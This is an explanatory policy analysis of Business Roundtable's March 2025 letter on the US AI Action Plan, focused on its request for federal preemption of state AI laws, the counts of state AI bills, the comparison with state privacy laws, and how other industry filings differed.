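# Business Roundtable's March 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

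## Who is Business Roundtable, and what was it responding to?

In March 2025 Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies, sent the White House its suggestions for a national plan on artificial intelligence. The letter covered data centers, technical standards, research, worker training and export controls. Business Roundtable also asked for federal AI legislation "with strong preemption", meaning that it would override the AI rules states were writing.

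The letter's text is undated. It cites a count of state bills as of March 2025, and Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists the association among those that commented before the 15 March deadline, so the letter dates from the first half of that month.

### The association and its members

Business Roundtable's members are chief executives, who also lead the committees that set its policy positions. The list of past chairs on its website begins in October 1972 with W.B. Murphy of Campbell Soup, followed by the heads of Alcoa, DuPont and General Motors. By the association's own figures, its members' companies "support" one in four American jobs, which is looser than employing that many people, and almost a quarter of US GDP. In the Fortune article *CEOs of America's biggest companies detail how to achieve 'responsible A.I.'*, Kahn (2022) called the association an influential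 lobbying group.

At the time of the letter, Chuck Robbins, head of the network equipment maker Cisco, chaired Business Roundtable, and Joshua Bolten was its chief executive. Robbins remained chair on the board announced for 2026. Bolten's tenure was ending by September 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed Kristen Silverberg's appointment to lead the association (*U.S. Chamber Congratulates Josh Bolten and Kristen Silverberg, Business Roundtable*, 2026). Adena Friedman of the stock exchange operator Nasdaq speaks for the members on technology policy on Business Roundtable's *Technology* page.

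Judging by their sectors rather than a count, most of these companies are deployers of AI, which use AI systems in their business, and a smaller number are developers, which build them. Business Roundtable's *Board of Directors* page from around the time of the letter lists Apple and Cisco, but also General Motors, the electric utility Exelon, Home Depot, JPMorganChase, Eastman Chemical and the construction firm Bechtel. An older copy of the *Members* page includes 3M, the healthcare company Abbott and the water heater maker A.O. Smith.

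Examples from member companies help show what "deployer" means here. In a letter to the White House science office, Business Roundtable (2023) described how Visa scores card transactions for fraud risk before they go through, and how Dell works with factory managers to find places where a machine learning model can flag defects for people to analyze. The letter also describes members that supply AI tools to others, such as SAS, which sells a platform with tools for detecting bias in models, and Booz Allen, which sells one for engineering and deploying AI systems. In 2025 the association called its members' companies "among the world's largest developers and deployers of AI". Both descriptions are plausible, but a rule about how companies may use AI to hire, lend or insure affects far more of these members than a rule about how to train the most capable models.

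### What it had said about AI before 2025

Business Roundtable set out its position on AI regulation in two documents on 26 January 2022. The "Roadmap for Responsible AI" listed ten principles for companies, and the second document listed ten policy recommendations for government. In the recommendations, Business Roundtable asked regulators to write rules for specific uses of AI instead of regulating the technology as a whole, to look for gaps in existing law before adding new law, and to aim enforcement at "bad actors". It also suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision, and safe harbors, which protect companies from penalties if they follow an agreed practice.

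The ten recommendations do not include a request for Congress to preempt state AI law. The closest is a call to "minimize conflicting requirements", which concerns differences between countries. However, the recommendations include a reference to Business Roundtable's separate framework for a national consumer privacy law. Under that framework, the federal law "should pre-empt any provision" of state or local law on how organizations collect, use or share personal data. State attorneys general could enforce the federal law in federal court, but individuals could not sue under it. So by 2022 Business Roundtable had already worked out a model of federal preemption with state enforcement for privacy law.

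On 7 July 2023, Business Roundtable responded to the Biden administration's request for comments on national AI priorities. It said that any AI rules should depend on the risk of the particular use and be consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It warned that federal agencies might issue conflicting AI guidance, and complained that differing privacy laws across jurisdictions were taking up time and money that companies could otherwise spend on governing their AI. As before, it asked Congress for a "preemptive approach" to privacy but not to AI.

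Business Roundtable later released a series of white papers on AI. In its summary of them, it favored "a harmonized approach" to AI risk and wanted lawmakers to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI models, a basis in statute and proper funding. The summary's recommendations do not include preemption, and rules can be harmonized without overriding the states. On this record, Business Roundtable had long sought preemption but probably first sought it for state AI laws in March 2025. In the letter, it cites companies' experience with state privacy laws as the reason to expect trouble from state AI laws.

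### The request for information

A change of administration prompted the letter. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* recounts that President Trump's new government quickly rolled back President Biden's executive order on AI. Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed the president's advisers to write an AI Action Plan. According to the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), they had 180 days, which put the deadline at 22 July.

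On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting public comment before the government writes a policy. It collected responses through the National Science Foundation and NITRD, a coordination office for federal computing research, so Business Roundtable addressed its letter to a NITRD official. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reported that the office wanted to hear the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan, and that suggested topics included education, research, cybersecurity and data privacy. Mintz also lists data centers, chips, open-source development and government procurement.

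NITRD's docket page, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, lists among the plan's aims ensuring that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". Anyone with a complaint about regulation could take that as an invitation to comment. Business Roundtable was therefore making its request to a sympathetic government, although the stated aim does not single out the states.

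Comments closed on 15 March. Early reports put the total at 8,755, and at first the public could see only the letters that commenters chose to release. The government later published 10,068 responses, after NITRD had removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, built a searchable database of the recommendations, which it presented as a way to find good ideas among them.

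An RFI is not binding, and the agency has no duty to respond to the comments it receives. By contrast, when a federal agency proposes a regulation, it generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not. Business Roundtable's letter also says at the end that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". If a passage in the eventual plan resembles one in the letter, that alone cannot establish that officials took it from there, especially when other commenters were asking for the same thing.

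### What preemption means

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption, and it happens in two main ways.

Suppose Congress requires employers to tell job applicants when software screens their applications, and one state also requires employers to have that software audited for bias every year. Whether the state's audit rule stands depends first on the wording of the federal law. If that law says states may not impose their own requirements on hiring software, it overrides the audit rule through what is called express preemption.

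If the federal law doesn't address state law, a court will still find implied preemption if an employer cannot obey both laws, or if the state rule stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. It may also find implied preemption if federal regulation of the subject is so thorough that Congress evidently left no room for the states. The audit rule would probably survive the first test, since an employer can both notify applicants and commission an audit. Lawyers would argue over the other two, possibly for years and with different results in different courts, so a business group that wants certainty has good reason to ask for express preemption.

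Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, so employers everywhere would have to notify applicants, and the one state could keep its audits. A federal ceiling does not let states be stricter, so employers everywhere would have to notify applicants, but the state would lose its audits. Supporters of either can call for a "national framework" for AI, meaning a single set of federal rules. Business Roundtable uses neither word in its letter, but it complains about a patchwork of differing state rules. Only a ceiling would remove that patchwork, because a floor would still let up to fifty states add their own rules.

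The White House could not grant this request by putting it in the plan, because an action plan is a statement of policy without the force of law. Through the plan, the White House can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, for instance to challenge a state law in court or attach conditions to certain grants. An agency can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it, and in March 2025 no statute gave any agency general authority over AI. Displacing state AI laws as a class would therefore generally take an act of Congress. Accordingly, Business Roundtable's letter asks the administration to "work with Congress on legislative solutions".

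### The law in March 2025

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law or set general duties for the companies that build or use AI systems, and Biden's executive order, the closest thing to a federal program, had been revoked. Existing federal law still covered many uses of AI indirectly. For example, a bank that turned down borrowers because of their race broke the fair lending laws whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

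Colorado had gone furthest among the states. Its AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, healthcare or schooling. Developers and deployers would have to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers would also have to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, tell people when a system was being used to help make a decision about them, and offer a way to appeal an adverse decision. The act names the NIST framework, which Business Roundtable had praised in 2023, as one standard for judging whether a company's program is reasonable. In March 2025 the act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, so companies faced the cost of preparing for it but had no experience of complying with it.

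California nearly enacted a very different kind of law. SB 1047 covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and applied mainly to those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A day earlier, he had signed a law on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. Business Roundtable cited that law in a letter in autumn 2025 as an example of the state rules it wanted Congress to preempt.

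Colorado's act was the greater concern for an association with this membership. SB 1047 would have bound a handful of AI developers, while the Colorado act would reach banks, insurers, hospitals and large employers that had never trained a model but used one to make decisions about people in Colorado.

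## What did the letter ask for, and does its argument hold up?

Preemption takes up one paragraph of Business Roundtable's letter. Most of the rest is about what the government could supply to companies that build or use AI, such as data, permits and trained workers.

### The requests in order

The association first argued that government datasets are usually larger than private ones and more representative of the population, so developers could use them to reduce bias and build better models. Agencies often have a duty to publish data, but the association said they neglect the unclassified datasets that would help most. It asked for more of these datasets, and for partnerships between government and companies to widen access to computing power.

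The letter asked the government to develop voluntary standards with industry, academics, civil society and foreign partners. As in 2023, it cited the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as the model and asked for other federal guidance on AI to be consistent with the framework.

As in 2022, the association asked the government to look for gaps in existing law before adding regulations. It said any new rules should be narrow, allow for routine low-risk uses, avoid unnecessary reporting, and address "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". This last test suits some risks better than others. A regulator can check whether a lending model has turned down qualified applicants, but a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be passed before one happens. The association did not explain what evidence it would accept in that case.

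Business Roundtable also asked for faster permits for data centers and for the power supply and broadband they depend on. It wanted agencies to shorten environmental reviews, tell applicants early whether their applications are complete, and move the paperwork online. It recommended federal research funding, especially for basic science, and partnerships with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and with the Energy and Defense Departments' laboratories. The government could use these partnerships to steer research toward neglected subjects such as AI for cybersecurity. The workforce section has less substance. It describes what member companies already do, such as hiring for skills instead of degrees, and calls for job training reforms without naming any.

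The letter is most specific about export controls. It proposed an Export Control Advisory Board, a standing group of private-sector members with security clearances. Officials would explain the national security reasons for planned controls, and the members would explain what the controls might cost. The letter also listed seven practices for the Commerce Department bureau that writes the controls, including studying a control's economic effects before imposing it, taking public comments, and pressing allies to adopt comparable controls. Exporters would get more notice and more influence, and the government would probably take longer to impose new controls.

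### The preemption paragraph

In a five-sentence paragraph, Business Roundtable asks the administration to work with Congress on legislation that would "preserve a national framework for AI" and avoid a patchwork of state rules. It argues that states are acting because the federal government has not, that they have introduced over 700 bills, and that companies have already struggled with a similar patchwork in privacy law. In the last sentence, it requests "strong preemption" and promises protection for consumers and certainty for businesses.

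"Preserve" is an odd verb, since Congress had not created a framework to preserve. The association clearly wanted legislation, but it left out most of the details. It did not ask for a moratorium, under which states would have to stop making or enforcing certain AI laws for a set period.

The letter does not define "strong" preemption, so Business Roundtable could have meant a broad or a narrow version. The US Chamber of Commerce later argued for the broad version in its *Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, a 2026 privacy bill. It said strong preemption means displacing all state laws "related to" data privacy and security, and faulted an earlier bill for displacing only what the federal law "covered". If a federal law required only notice, a state that requires audits of hiring software could argue that its rule survives under the narrower wording, but it would probably lose under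 the broader one.

The association also did not say whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Its complaint about a patchwork suggests a ceiling, but Congress could set a ceiling for hiring software and a floor for chatbots that talk to children. The association did not say in the letter whether general state laws, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring, should still apply when a model rejects the applicant. It did not address enforcement either, although its privacy framework had specified who could sue.

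The most important omission is that Business Roundtable doesn't say which federal duties would replace the state ones. "Protection for consumers" could mean impact assessments and appeals, as in Colorado's act, or only a notice. Elsewhere in the letter, the association asks for narrow rules and little reporting. If Congress followed that advice and also barred states from going further, companies would probably end up with fewer duties, rather than the same duties in one place. There may be good reasons to want that, but the patchwork of state laws isn't one of them, because Congress could also end it by applying the strictest state's rules everywhere.

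The letter doesn't specify the duties, so nobody can judge its promise to consumers. Leaving them out is understandable in a reply to an RFI, since few commenters would draft a bill in five sentences.

### The count of state bills

The letter's only statistic on state AI law is that legislators in 47 states had introduced over 700 AI-related bills by March 2025, the same number as in all of 2024. Its footnote cites a tracker kept by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation for clients.

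The letter's 2024 figure of 700 bills does not match the tracker. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page lists 635 bills in 45 states for that year, 99 of which became law. It also lists 107 bills in Congress, for a total of 742, so Business Roundtable may have compared state bills in 2025 with state and federal bills in 2024. If so, the mistake weakened its case, because the states had already exceeded their 2024 total by March. In its autumn 2025 letter, Business Roundtable counted over 1,100 state bills and called this nearly double the 2024 number, which fits 635 better than 700.

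The bigger problem is that MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly in its tracker. The count includes bills on study committees, subsidies for AI investment, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and even "right to compute" bills, which protect people's freedom to own and use computing power. Some of these bills would help AI companies, and most bills of any kind fail.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* has the totals for the full year. Of 1,208 bills, 144 became law. Deepfakes were the subject of 67 of those laws, another 22 bound only public agencies, and 27 imposed no duties at all. The remaining 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers. Applying these rates to the letter's figure gives:

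- 700 × 144 ÷ 1,208 ≈ 83 laws
- 700 × 28 ÷ 1,208 ≈ 16 laws that bind private developers or deployers

This is only a rough guide. Nobody knew the 2025 rates in March 2025, and at the 2024 rate 700 bills would yield about 109 laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a November snapshot, also explains that New York often needs a pair of companion bills to pass one law. MultiState counts each pair as two bills introduced but one law passed. The 700 bills therefore contained fewer than 700 separate proposals, and each proposal had a somewhat better than 12% chance of passing.

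Most of the binding laws are narrow. Of the 26 that existed at the time of the snapshot, 15 applied to deployers in a particular industry or use. For instance, Nevada barred utilities from letting AI make the final decision on cutting service in an emergency, and California required food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person. Legislators also introduced about a dozen bills with broad duties for deployers, but none of those resembling Colorado's act became law. So the kind of law Business Roundtable's members had most reason to worry about did not spread that year.

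Other researchers used different criteria for which bills to count. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, counts only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. It excludes bills on criminal law or elections and bills that mention AI only in passing, but includes rules for government agencies that would affect the agencies' suppliers. Its total for enacted laws includes nine bills still awaiting a governor's decision.

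*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, compares a Vanderbilt University database of all AI bills with IAPP's tracker, which includes only general rules for private organizations. It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that some of the bills only create task forces or allocate funding. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reviews laws from 2023 to 2025 using data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports a separate count kept by New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

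| Source | What it counts | Bills | Laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| MultiState | Duties on private developers or deployers, 2025 | not given | 28 |
| Brennen | AI laws, 2025 | not given | 159 |
| Winters and Weiland, from Vanderbilt | All AI bills, to August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| Winters and Weiland, from IAPP | General private-sector rules, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
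| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect companies, to October 2025 | 210 | 20 |
| Hayden | Anything AI-related, 2023–2025 | not given | 276 |
| Hayden | Duties on developers or deployers, 2023–2025 | not given | 33 |

The broad totals vary widely, but every count limited to rules for private companies comes to a few dozen laws at most. But the number of bills aimed at companies has grown quickly. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 private-sector AI bills in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

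Hayden also argues that the state laws amount to a consensus because they share aims such as disclosure, human control of important decisions and the safety of children. This describes the aims fairly, but Hayden concedes that the laws differ in their definitions and language, so companies still have to comply with different requirements.

State legislative activity remained high in 2026. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures had tracked over 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 a year earlier, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado cutting back its own act.

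### What the counts leave out

The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on companies, but Business Roundtable has a better case than this statistic alone would support.

A single broad law in a large state can change what companies do everywhere. California's SB 53, which passed several months after the letter, adds only one to the tally. It requires large frontier model developers to publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks, and to send the state summaries of certain catastrophic risk assessments. Developers don't usually train a separate model for California, so a framework written for that state will in practice cover users in other states too.

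New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three. Illinois added outside audits from 2028. OpenAI dropped its opposition to the Illinois bill and endorsed it as part of a "reverse federalism" that creates a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). If other states copy these laws closely, frontier developers will have less reason to complain about fifty different sets of rules. They could still object that a few state legislatures are setting policy for the whole country, but that is a different argument from the letter's.

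The differences between states matter more for deployers, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot. MultiState notes that California's 2025 law on companion chatbots exempts customer service bots. Gluck and colleagues report that Maine's law of the same year covers any software that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so the bank has to disclose that its chatbot is not human if customers could reasonably be misled.

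Employers face a similar problem. Colorado will require them to disclose automated hiring tools from January 2027, and Connecticut will do so from October 2027. MultiState reports that Colorado's draft regulations would also require disclosures after adverse outcomes and a right to meaningful human review. California's SB 947 covers firing and discipline. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions, which no other state does. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must give the employee a notice with the decision and, on request, describe the employee data behind it. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

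A national employer could combine the three states' requirements in one process and use it everywhere. This would be simpler than running a different process in each state, but the employer would follow the strictest rules even where no law required it. Critics who count only laws on frontier developers miss these burdens. In the sample Gluck and colleagues used, about 3% of bills were mainly about frontier or foundation models, while about 21% were about employment and high-risk automated decisions.

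A bill can also cost companies money before it passes, or even if it never does. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a New York bill, similar to Colorado's original act, that the state Senate passed and sent to the Assembly in June. The bill would require independent audits of high-risk systems, and a large bank might want to start documenting its models before knowing whether it will become law. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's act did some of that work for requirements the legislature later removed. However, a long debate in Congress over preemption creates the same kind of uncertainty.

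The size of these costs is harder to determine. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned when announcing its latest report on state AI laws that differing definitions, duties and enforcement can raise compliance costs, but it gave no figure (CCIA, 2026).

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the vast majority of the 2025 measures harmless. But he judged from the first bills of 2026 that a "true patchwork" was possible and perhaps likely. His judgment is useful evidence because he had dismissed the headline count himself. On this view, the letter was wrong about the size of the problem in March 2025 but may have been right about where the states were heading.

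### The comparison with state privacy laws

The association had little experience of state AI laws to draw on, so it pointed to state privacy laws. It wrote that the patchwork of these laws hinders innovation and companies' ability to serve consumers, but it gave no example, cost estimate or source.

Business Roundtable had made this complaint for years. In a May 2024 letter to Congress, Business Roundtable (2024) said it had called for a federal consumer privacy law since 2018. PYMNTS's *US CEOs Ask Congress To Pass Data Privacy Law* covers an earlier letter that 51 chief executives signed. The association has since joined other business groups in supporting a federal bill to end the "confusing patchwork" described in *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation*.

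The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors preemption. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimates that if all fifty states passed privacy laws, the costs to businesses outside each state could exceed $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses. The Benton Institute's summary of the paper gives the annual cost as $98 billion to $112 billion.

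The estimate is for fifty state privacy laws, but four years later there were far fewer. Business Roundtable referred to privacy laws from 20 state legislatures in a statement to Congress. Large states also account for much of the cost. According to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*, the model's estimate for California's law was $78 billion a year, including $32 billion outside the state. The $32 billion is around 30% of the out-of-state total for all fifty states.

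The cost also depends on how much compliance work companies can reuse across states. A retailer that has built a system for deleting Californians' data on request can use most of it for Virginians. ITIF's more recent work suggests that the state laws overlap a lot. Johnson (2026) calls the patchwork unworkable in the long term, but finds more significant areas of agreement than disagreement among the laws, including on key definitions and consumer rights. The US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses fear higher litigation and compliance costs from other states' privacy and AI laws, though this survey evidence measures expectations rather than actual costs.

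Even if the privacy patchwork is as costly as ITIF estimates, the comparison with AI is loose. State privacy laws mostly regulate the same things, so a national company has to comply with many slightly different versions of similar rules. State AI laws range from therapy chatbots to rental pricing software, and most of them will never apply to many companies. There is therefore less duplication, but it is also harder for Congress to write one law that replaces them all.

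The experience with privacy law also gives a reason to let states go first. In its statement supporting the SECURE Data Act, Business Roundtable stressed that 1,119 Democrats and 1,449 Republicans in those 20 legislatures had voted for the laws used to develop the bill. Those votes are good evidence of bipartisan support, but most of the laws would not have existed to draw on if Congress had preempted the states in 2018, when the association began asking for a federal law.

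Finally, a single national law could still be expensive. ITIF (2022) estimated that a federal law modeled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would cost the US $122 billion a year, while a more targeted one would cost $6 billion. The $122 billion is higher than ITIF's estimate of the out-of-state costs of fifty state laws, but the two are not fully comparable because $106 billion of that total is "hidden costs" to the wider economy. Either federal law could completely preempt state laws, so whether companies saved money would depend on the duties Congress chose. Business Roundtable's letter did not specify any for AI.

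## How did the letter differ from other industry submissions?

Several other commenters asked for preemption, and IBM did so before Business Roundtable. The requests differed mainly in scope, as the large AI developers that wanted preemption mostly targeted state rules on frontier models and said much less about the rules on hiring, lending and insurance that affect most of Business Roundtable's members. Some commenters also described what they would accept in exchange for preemption, but Business Roundtable did not.

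### Which state laws companies wanted to displace

OpenAI made the most unusual proposal, a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department (Lehane, 2025). Companies that joined would keep the government informed about AI's risks and most advanced capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from some liability. This protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047.

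Preemption normally stops a state law from applying to anyone. Under OpenAI's proposal, the law would stop applying only to participating companies, so two developers in San Francisco could face different rules depending on whether they had joined. This would give companies a reason to cooperate with federal testers. However, Lehane did not say how much a company would have to share to qualify, so a state might lose an enforceable safety rule and the public might get very little in return.

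Lehane introduced the partnership as relief from 781 state AI bills, a count that, like Business Roundtable's, is probably too broad. But the proposal specifically preempts only state rules on frontier model security, so it would not affect most of the 781 bills or Colorado's AI Act. In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The Commerce Department could perhaps set up the partnership by itself, but it could not offer companies preemption as part of the reward for joining.

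In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules, "especially for frontier AI development". The word "especially" suggests that Google would have liked to see other state AI laws go too, but its specific request was to preempt state laws "that affect frontier AI models".

Even this wording could cover a wide range of state laws. California's 2024 law on disclosing training data affects frontier models, although it is not a safety rule. Colorado's act arguably affects a frontier model whenever a bank uses one to assess loan applicants. In a blog post about its filing, Google used a narrower phrase, state rules "on frontier AI development", which would probably leave the bank's duties under Colorado's act in place. Congress would have to choose between these wordings,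 and the choice matters far more to the bank than to Google.

TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, asked for a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". It did not say who would adopt the standards, or by when. If nobody adopted them, the moratorium could last indefinitely, and companies content with it would have little reason to press Congress for standards. TechNet also proposed a voluntary partnership much like OpenAI's, in which companies and the government would share information about national security threats in exchange for federal "guardrails" that preempt restrictive state rules. This proposal is not limited to frontier models.

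The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz separated federal from state authority by distinguishing between building AI and using it. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, argued that the federal government must lead in regulating a national market for AI models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. Their summary of the firm's filing does not use the word "preemption" or specify a legal instrument, but the arrangement would leave states little room for their own rules on model development. Colorado's act would be difficult to classify because its ban on discriminating against borrowers clearly regulates conduct, but the act also places duties on the model's developer.

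IBM's request is the closest to Business Roundtable's. In its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), dated 28 February, IBM asked the administration to work with Congress on a federal bill "that preempts state AI legislation", and to do so soon because some state bills could take effect in 2026. IBM did not limit the request to frontier models.

Two large users of AI also wanted general preemption of state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Uber complained of inconsistent state laws and argued that many uses of AI in transport pose little risk. JPMorgan Chase, which runs more than 500 AI and machine learning systems, asked the federal government to preempt state laws and let existing financial regulators oversee AI at banks. The bank appears on Business Roundtable's list of board companies from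 around that time, so it probably made much the same request both on its own and through the group.

### What they would accept, and what states would keep

Unlike Business Roundtable, IBM named some duties for companies. It was willing to accept requirements to disclose when people are interacting with AI and which datasets a developer used to train a model. It also suggested that companies voluntarily assess the impact of high-risk systems and test them for bias, and that they be open about this testing. It opposed mandatory third-party audits.

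IBM's proposal is much weaker than Colorado's original act because it made impact assessments voluntary and did not include a right to appeal. If Congress had adopted it, a rejected applicant in Colorado would have lost protections, but members of Congress could at least have seen which protections would be lost before voting.

JPMorgan's position is also easier to evaluate than Business Roundtable's, because federal supervision of banks already exists. The bank argued that current rules on models, outside suppliers and data suit AI well, and it wanted nonbank lenders to meet the same standards. If Congress preempted state AI laws, a bank examiner could still ask how a lending model works. Many of Business Roundtable's other members, such as Home Depot, have no comparable federal supervisor, so the same approach would not work for an association that spans nearly every sector.

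The developers' offers centered on national security. OpenAI offered to share information voluntarily. TechNet went a little further, supporting "narrowly tailored requirements" for the models most likely to pose significant national security risks. It also wanted tax credits, grants and preference in government contracts for companies that invest in safety work, so taxpayers would fund part of what the industry was offering. Google supported a security-focused national framework for frontier models. None of these proposals would replace a state's protections for job applicants or borrowers, although a narrow preemption law would leave those protections in place.

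Andreessen Horowitz proposed enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection, and adding new rules where there are gaps. Business Roundtable similarly advised looking for gaps before regulating. Enforcing existing laws works best for harms that victims can discover and prove. If a model wrongly rejects someone for an apartment, the applicant may never learn that a model was involved, a problem that a state disclosure rule would address.

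Only Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet said what states should be able to do. TechNet would let states address "high-risk consumer-facing applications", but only where there is a clear gap and no existing regulation applies. A state could probably use this exception to regulate therapy chatbots. It would be harder to use for hiring software, since job applicants aren't consumers in the usual sense and discrimination law already covers employers.

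| Filing | Instrument | State rules displaced | Accepted in return | Left to states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business Roundtable | Act of Congress | AI rules, with no stated limit | Consumer protection, unspecified | Not stated |
| IBM | Act of Congress | AI legislation generally | Light transparency duties | Not stated |
| Google | Act of Congress | Laws that affect frontier models | A national framework focused on security | Not stated |
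| Lehane, for OpenAI | Voluntary partnership, with preemption by Congress | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that join | Voluntary information sharing | Other AI rules, by implication |
| TechNet | Voluntary partnership and a moratorium | Frontier development laws under the moratorium, "restrictive" rules under federal guardrails | Information sharing and narrow rules for the riskiest models | Some high-risk consumer uses |
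| Ramaswamy and colleagues, for Andreessen Horowitz | Federal leadership, form not stated | Rules on model development, by implication | Enforcement of existing law, with gaps filled | Policing of harmful conduct |

### Companies that did not clearly ask for preemption

Anthropic is the main exception among the frontier developers. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) makes recommendations on model testing, export controls, laboratory security and energy, but does not recommend preemption. The company wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and develop the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. It added that if there is evidence of critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them. The absence of a preemption request does not mean that Anthropic opposed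 preemption in March 2025.

Anthropic and Business Roundtable also disagreed about export controls. Under the rules at the time, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted to lower this limit because of the risk of smuggling, and to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Business Roundtable wanted the government to consult companies more before adding any new controls.

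BSA, the trade association for business software companies, came close to asking for federal preemption of state AI laws. Mitchell (2025) reports in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* that the association wanted "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard" for AI governance and said it would be confusing to have different rules from each agency and all 50 states. But BSA's own summary of the filing, *US* (2025), lists five recommendations, and preemption is not among them. A company can want one standard without wanting Congress to override the states, for instance if it expects states to copy a good federal model.

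The introduction to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's filing, *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025), doesn't mention state law, so it doesn't establish whether the Chamber, like Business Roundtable, wanted preemption at that point, although it did later. The Chamber shared Business Roundtable's concern about companies that use AI, and cited a finding that the share of small businesses using generative AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 40%. It favored filling gaps in existing law over broad new rules.

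The evidence on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is also limited. A short PYMNTS roundup mentions no request for preemption from any of the three, but it could easily have left one out. It reports that Meta warned of higher compliance costs from fragmented state rules. Microsoft's priorities included electricity, data and laws against deepfake fraud, and Amazon's included nuclear power and international standards.

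### What set Business Roundtable apart

IBM, Uber and JPMorgan also wanted general preemption, but Business Roundtable represented chief executives from nearly every sector, while IBM spoke for one company and TechNet for the technology industry and some related businesses. A member of Congress could more easily dismiss OpenAI's filing as an AI company's attempt to avoid regulation than a request from companies that mostly buy AI.

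However, these members are among the companies best able to cope with different state rules. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that complex rules give large companies an advantage because some startups have no lawyer on staff. If so, differing state rules are a bigger problem for a startup than for General Motors.

The letter also does not mention copyright, unlike several other industry submissions. OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet and BSA wanted to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material, and IBM defended fair use, the legal doctrine developers rely on to do this. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that such training is fair use.

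Business Roundtable refers to "adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes" without naming China, but OpenAI made China central to its case for preempting state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that these laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they put American developers at a disadvantage.

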